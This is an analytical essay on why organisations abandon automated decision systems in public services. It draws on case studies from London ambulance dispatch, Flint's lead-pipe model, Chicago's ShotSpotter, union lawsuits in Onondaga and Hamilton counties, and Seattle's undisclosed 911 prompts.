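The *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the system depended on almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and what it was doing. Radio black spots and equipment faults made that information unreliable, as did crews who pressed status buttons in the wrong order or took a different vehicle from the one recorded in the system. The software then sent ambulances that weren't the nearest, or sent two to one incident. Callers who had waited too long rang again,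 unanswered error messages filled the controllers' screens, and frustrated crews became less likely to press the right buttons, which made the information even worse.

Staff distrusted the system before it went live because months of trouble with its components had led them to expect failure. The service launched it with 81 known problems unresolved, and many staff lacked adequate training.

The inquiry concluded that the computers did not fail in a technical sense on 26 and 27 October. The software mostly did what its designers had intended, but the design was badly flawed. On the afternoon of 27 October the service switched to a partly manual method, in which staff still took calls on the computer but chose the ambulances themselves from printed details. This worked reasonably well until the early hours of 4 November, when the system slowed down and then froze. A programmer had left in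 code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out. The backup didn't take over, and staff went back to paper.

The distrust was therefore largely justified, and the replacement was better than the system, at least for that week. Repair took longer. The inquiry still recommended computer-aided dispatch for London, but with proper testing, more time and the support of the staff who would use it. The service introduced a new system in 1996, building it up in steps.

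London's controllers had used the automated system for barely two days when they went back to choosing ambulances themselves, so they still remembered how. But the launch had made the work harder by moving them to unfamiliar positions in the room and taking away their paper records. A centre that switched back today might do so after ten years of automatic proposals, when its controllers could be out of practice. When a later London dispatch system crashed in the first hour of 2017, controllers worked with pen and paper for nearly five hours, which the service said it had trained them to do.

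### Flint, 2017 to 2019

Flint, Michigan, stopped using a predictive model that was working. After lead contaminated the city's drinking water, it had to replace thousands of lead and galvanised steel pipes, but its records of where they lay were incomplete and often wrong. Researchers led by Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz built a model that used property records and the results of earlier digs to estimate which homes had dangerous pipes. City officials used the estimates to decide where to dig.

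In 2018, under a new contractor, the city stopped using the model and crews dug across whole neighbourhoods. Alexis Madrigal compared the results in The Atlantic's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

| | Homes where crews dug | Homes with pipes to replace | Share | Digs for each home found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, guided by the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% | 1.4 |
| 2018, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% | 6.7 |

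The figures somewhat exaggerate the model's advantage. Crews had already dealt with many of the most likely homes by 2018, so the share would probably have fallen even if they had kept following the model. A fair test would compare the two approaches on the homes that remained. But the drop is so large that the change of method probably contributed significantly to it.

Residents had good reason to want crews to dig and check their pipes. Officials had told them that their water was safe when it wasn't, and now a computer model was the only evidence that some of their pipes were safe. They could also see crews visit a neighbour and skip them. Digging at every home would give each household an answer it could believe, but the city would find the most lead for its money by using the model to choose where to dig. It could have done both by digging first at the homes most likely to have lead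 pipes and checking the others later.

The model therefore didn't need repair, but it lacked the support of residents and officials. A legal requirement eventually took the place of that support. In March 2019 a federal judge approved an agreement, in a lawsuit brought by residents and campaign groups, that required Flint to use the model's predictions again when choosing where to dig. A city that sets aside accurate advice for good political reasons may still be legally required to use it again.

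### Chicago, 2024

Chicago's dispute was harder to settle because the two sides couldn't agree on what counted as a correct alert. The city paid for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects probable gunshots and alerts the police, who send officers to the spot. The company advertised 97% accuracy, a figure that relied on police customers to report the system's mistakes.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's inspector general, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed that officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded result.

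The positive predictive value could lie almost anywhere between these two figures, because each can count alerts wrongly. An alert set off by a firework counts as a success in the company's figure if no officer reports the mistake, while an alert for real gunfire counts as a failure in the inspector general's if the shooter picks up the cartridge cases and drives off. The 9.1% does show how seldom a response led to evidence, which matters a good deal to a department that is short of officers.

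The inspector general also found that some officers had cited a neighbourhood's history of alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone. That goes beyond the system's purpose. Even an accurate alert about a gunshot last month gives officers very little information about someone walking down the street today.

The alerts had a drawback for other callers as well. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used ShotSpotter's district-by-district introduction in Chicago to estimate that it delayed the dispatch of officers to urgent 911 calls by about a minute, and their arrival by nearly two minutes. Officers searching for cartridge cases can't answer another call. The evidence comes from working police and dispatchers, though districts may also have changed in other ways at the time. The estimates don't include the benefit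 to shooting victims whom officers found because of an alert when nobody had called 911, and the system's supporters put great weight on such cases.

The two sides in Chicago never agreed on a full comparison of those rescues with the delays. The city might have reduced the delays without ending the contract, for example by giving alerts a lower priority when no caller had reported shots. Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised in his campaign to end the contract. The police superintendent wanted to keep the system, and the city council voted 33 to 14 for a measure intended to save it. The argument ended up being about who had the authority to decide, with Johnson maintaining that the council did not. The service ended on 22 September 2024. Staff distrust is an unlikely explanation for the withdrawal, because police leaders supported the system.

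### The reasons organisations give

Wider surveys of abandoned systems record staff distrust poorly. Chappidi and Singh identified 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents and recorded every reason that contributed to each decision. The table shows these alongside the 17 cases from their survey, including the five systems that organisations kept.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
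|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance | 81 (89%) | 3 |
| Criticism or resistance from the public, experts or staff | 48 (53%) | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 38 (42%) | 1 |
| Problems in development or performance | 26 (29%) | 14 |
| Cost, time or lack of expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 |
| Changes or conflicts within the organisation | 3 (3%) | 9 |

The paper's own summary table gives slightly different counts for the database, including 10 cases for the last row. Poor performance in a pilot or in use contributed to 23 of the 91 cases, about a quarter. Staff distrust has no separate row because employees' objections are grouped with those of campaigners and the general public under criticism and resistance, so we can't tell from the study how often staff brought a system down.

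The two columns differ so much mainly because their cases came from different sources. People add a system to an incident database when it has harmed someone or caused a scandal, and 85% of those systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them. Practitioners know about projects that ran out of money or never had good enough data. A centre that reads only about scandals will underestimate how often data and cost problems end a project.

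The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University examined 61 cancelled government systems in *Automating Public Services* (2022). The most common reason for cancellation, in about half of the cases, was doubt within government about whether the system was effective. Public criticism, media investigations and legal action were also common reasons. Accuracy and usefulness may therefore matter more in government than the incident database suggests, although the two studies sorted reasons differently.

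In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Nari Johnson and colleagues (2024) use 40 public cases to describe how systems come to be withdrawn. They describe a six-stage campaign that runs from the discovery of a harm, through publicity and negotiation, to the end of the system. As Chappidi and Singh point out, this account covers systems abandoned because of real or possible harm, most of them already in use. It fits Chicago fairly well but not Flint, where the harm came from setting the model aside.

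Published accounts of why a system was withdrawn can also be incomplete. Chappidi and Singh write that Stanford University's spokesperson mentioned only maintenance costs when the university took down a public demonstration of its language model Alpaca, which critics had accused of producing misinformation. The Register reported in March 2023 that the spokesperson also cited inadequate content filters. Agencies may leave out reasons themselves, and one in a legal dispute has a motive to say only that it is saving money.

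Withdrawal is not always permanent. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the system had come back, sometimes in another place or with one feature removed. HireVue, for example, dropped facial analysis from its hiring software but kept the rest. A dispatch centre that withdraws a system should therefore keep its logs and test results, since a later manager may well consider buying it again.

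### Systems that staff have quietly stopped using

These studies count decisions by organisations, so they miss systems that remain on the screen after staff have stopped acting on them. A centre can detect this by hiding the advice on some shifts and checking whether decisions differ. In the Swedish ambulance trial, showing the advice raised agreement with the model by 27 percentage points. If that difference shrank to nearly zero, staff would have stopped acting on the advice, even if their decisions still matched it in most cases.

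Quietly ignoring a system can be a sensible response to bad advice, but it is a poor way to end the system's use. The centre still pays for it, and dispatchers still have to dismiss every prompt. It is also unfair to staff, because a dispatcher who ignores a prompt, as all her colleagues do, may still have to explain herself if the prompt turns out to have been right. Managers who find this should either repair the system or officially withdraw it, so that nobody is held responsible for advice that all the staff ignore.

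A service can also officially withdraw only part of a system. For a week in 1992, London's ambulance controllers took calls on the computer but ignored its choice of ambulance. A dispatch centre today could keep a system's transcripts and turn off its recommendations.

### The Onondaga County lawsuit

In October 2026 a union sued Onondaga County, New York, over AI that answers certain non-emergency calls. *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (Moss, 2026) reports that the union wants the county to stop using the AI. The union, the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), filed the suit for the county's dispatchers and argues that state law forbids transferring government employees' work to AI software, according to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues* (2026). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

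The union is probably relying on a law that took effect on 19 December 2025. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the law protects county and city employees, among others. The law prohibits uses of AI that displace them, transfer their existing duties or affect their rights under a collective agreement.

If that is the legal question, the software's accuracy hardly matters, because even a system that never made a mistake could take over a dispatcher's duties. The lawsuit also doesn't show that dispatchers distrust the software, since someone can object to it because they think it works well.

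A ruling against automatic answering might not affect the county's decision support tools, because they leave the call with a person. Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls* describes these earlier tools, made by the company Prepared, which officials hoped would reduce burnout at a badly understaffed centre. But a court that read "transfer of existing duties" broadly could ask whether the tools took over note-taking that staff used to do. If the county has to turn off the answering software, the same short-staffed centre will have to take those calls, so what should matter most to callers is how its service would compare with the software's.

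A similar dispute in Ohio stopped a system before launch. In *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*, DeLancey (2026) reported in July that the county had planned to use AI on its non-emergency lines until the dispatchers' union sent a cease-and-desist letter in late June. The county therefore has no results from live calls to help it decide what to do with the system.

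### Seattle's undisclosed prompts

Seattle's dispute is about decision support for medical emergencies. When Beekman reported on the nurse-line prompts in June 2026, software had been analysing residents' 911 medical calls for more than two years without disclosure to callers or public review. The city had not assessed it under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of certain technologies that observe or analyse people. The fire department could not provide a detailed account of its payments to Corti, which come to about $260,000 a year.

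The city technology officer who warned the department about bias in 2019 also recommended that it plan to share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her recommendations seem to have had little effect. The University of Washington's evaluation was under way by September. In early November, FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reported that experts wanted the city to suspend the system until it had completed a public evaluation. The city had not announced a suspension by then.

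Only the public, not the dispatchers, is known to have lost trust here. Seattle can't yet say whether that loss reflects bad advice. The department had no figures on outcomes to share, and Beekman reports that since changing its ambulance contract in 2022, the city has not tracked how long ambulances ordered by the nurses take to arrive. Without that data, the city can't tell when a wrong transfer has delayed an ambulance, which is one of the most serious results of such a mistake.

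Turning off the prompts would not fix those waits. The retiree waited more than ten hours before the prompts existed, and dispatchers could still transfer callers on their own judgement, though they would probably transfer fewer if the prompts caused the earlier rise. Time limits for the nurses' ambulances would protect every caller on the nurse line, but the city has less freedom to change the ambulance service than the software, because the ambulance company signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to the limits.

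Hiding the prompts on randomly chosen shifts would let the university compare transfers and outcomes with and without them. People who object to software listening to their calls would not be satisfied, because the software would still have to listen to record what it would have advised. The city could meet part of their objection by telling callers about the software and carrying out the surveillance review. Mayor Katie Wilson's office has promised a framework for reassessing AI uses the city has already authorised, which could also establish who has the authority to end this one. The fire department has begun a separate note-taking pilot with the same supplier, this time with a published assessment and a notice to patients.

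### Whether attribution bias caused any of these withdrawals

None of the cases here shows that people abandoned a system because they blamed it unfairly. To show that, a researcher would have to establish what caused the errors, find that staff or officials systematically blamed something else, and show that they gave up the system for that reason.

In London, managers could blame crews for pressing the wrong buttons, and crews could blame the computer. Both were partly right, but the design was poor enough to justify withdrawing the system even if nobody was biased. Flint's residents may have extended their distrust of officials to the model, much as volunteers in experiments generalise from one failed algorithm to others, but a wish for certainty about their own pipes explains their attitude just as well. In Chicago, some critics may have counted every alert without evidence as the machine's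 mistake, even when a gunman had left nothing behind. This plausibly explains part of the argument, but the delays to other 911 calls would have been a reason to reconsider the system anyway.

The Onondaga lawsuit is about duties and the Seattle dispute is largely about secrecy, so both can be explained without attribution bias. A centre could produce better evidence than any of these cases by surveying its staff after an error, then tracking their use of the system until they return to it or give it up.
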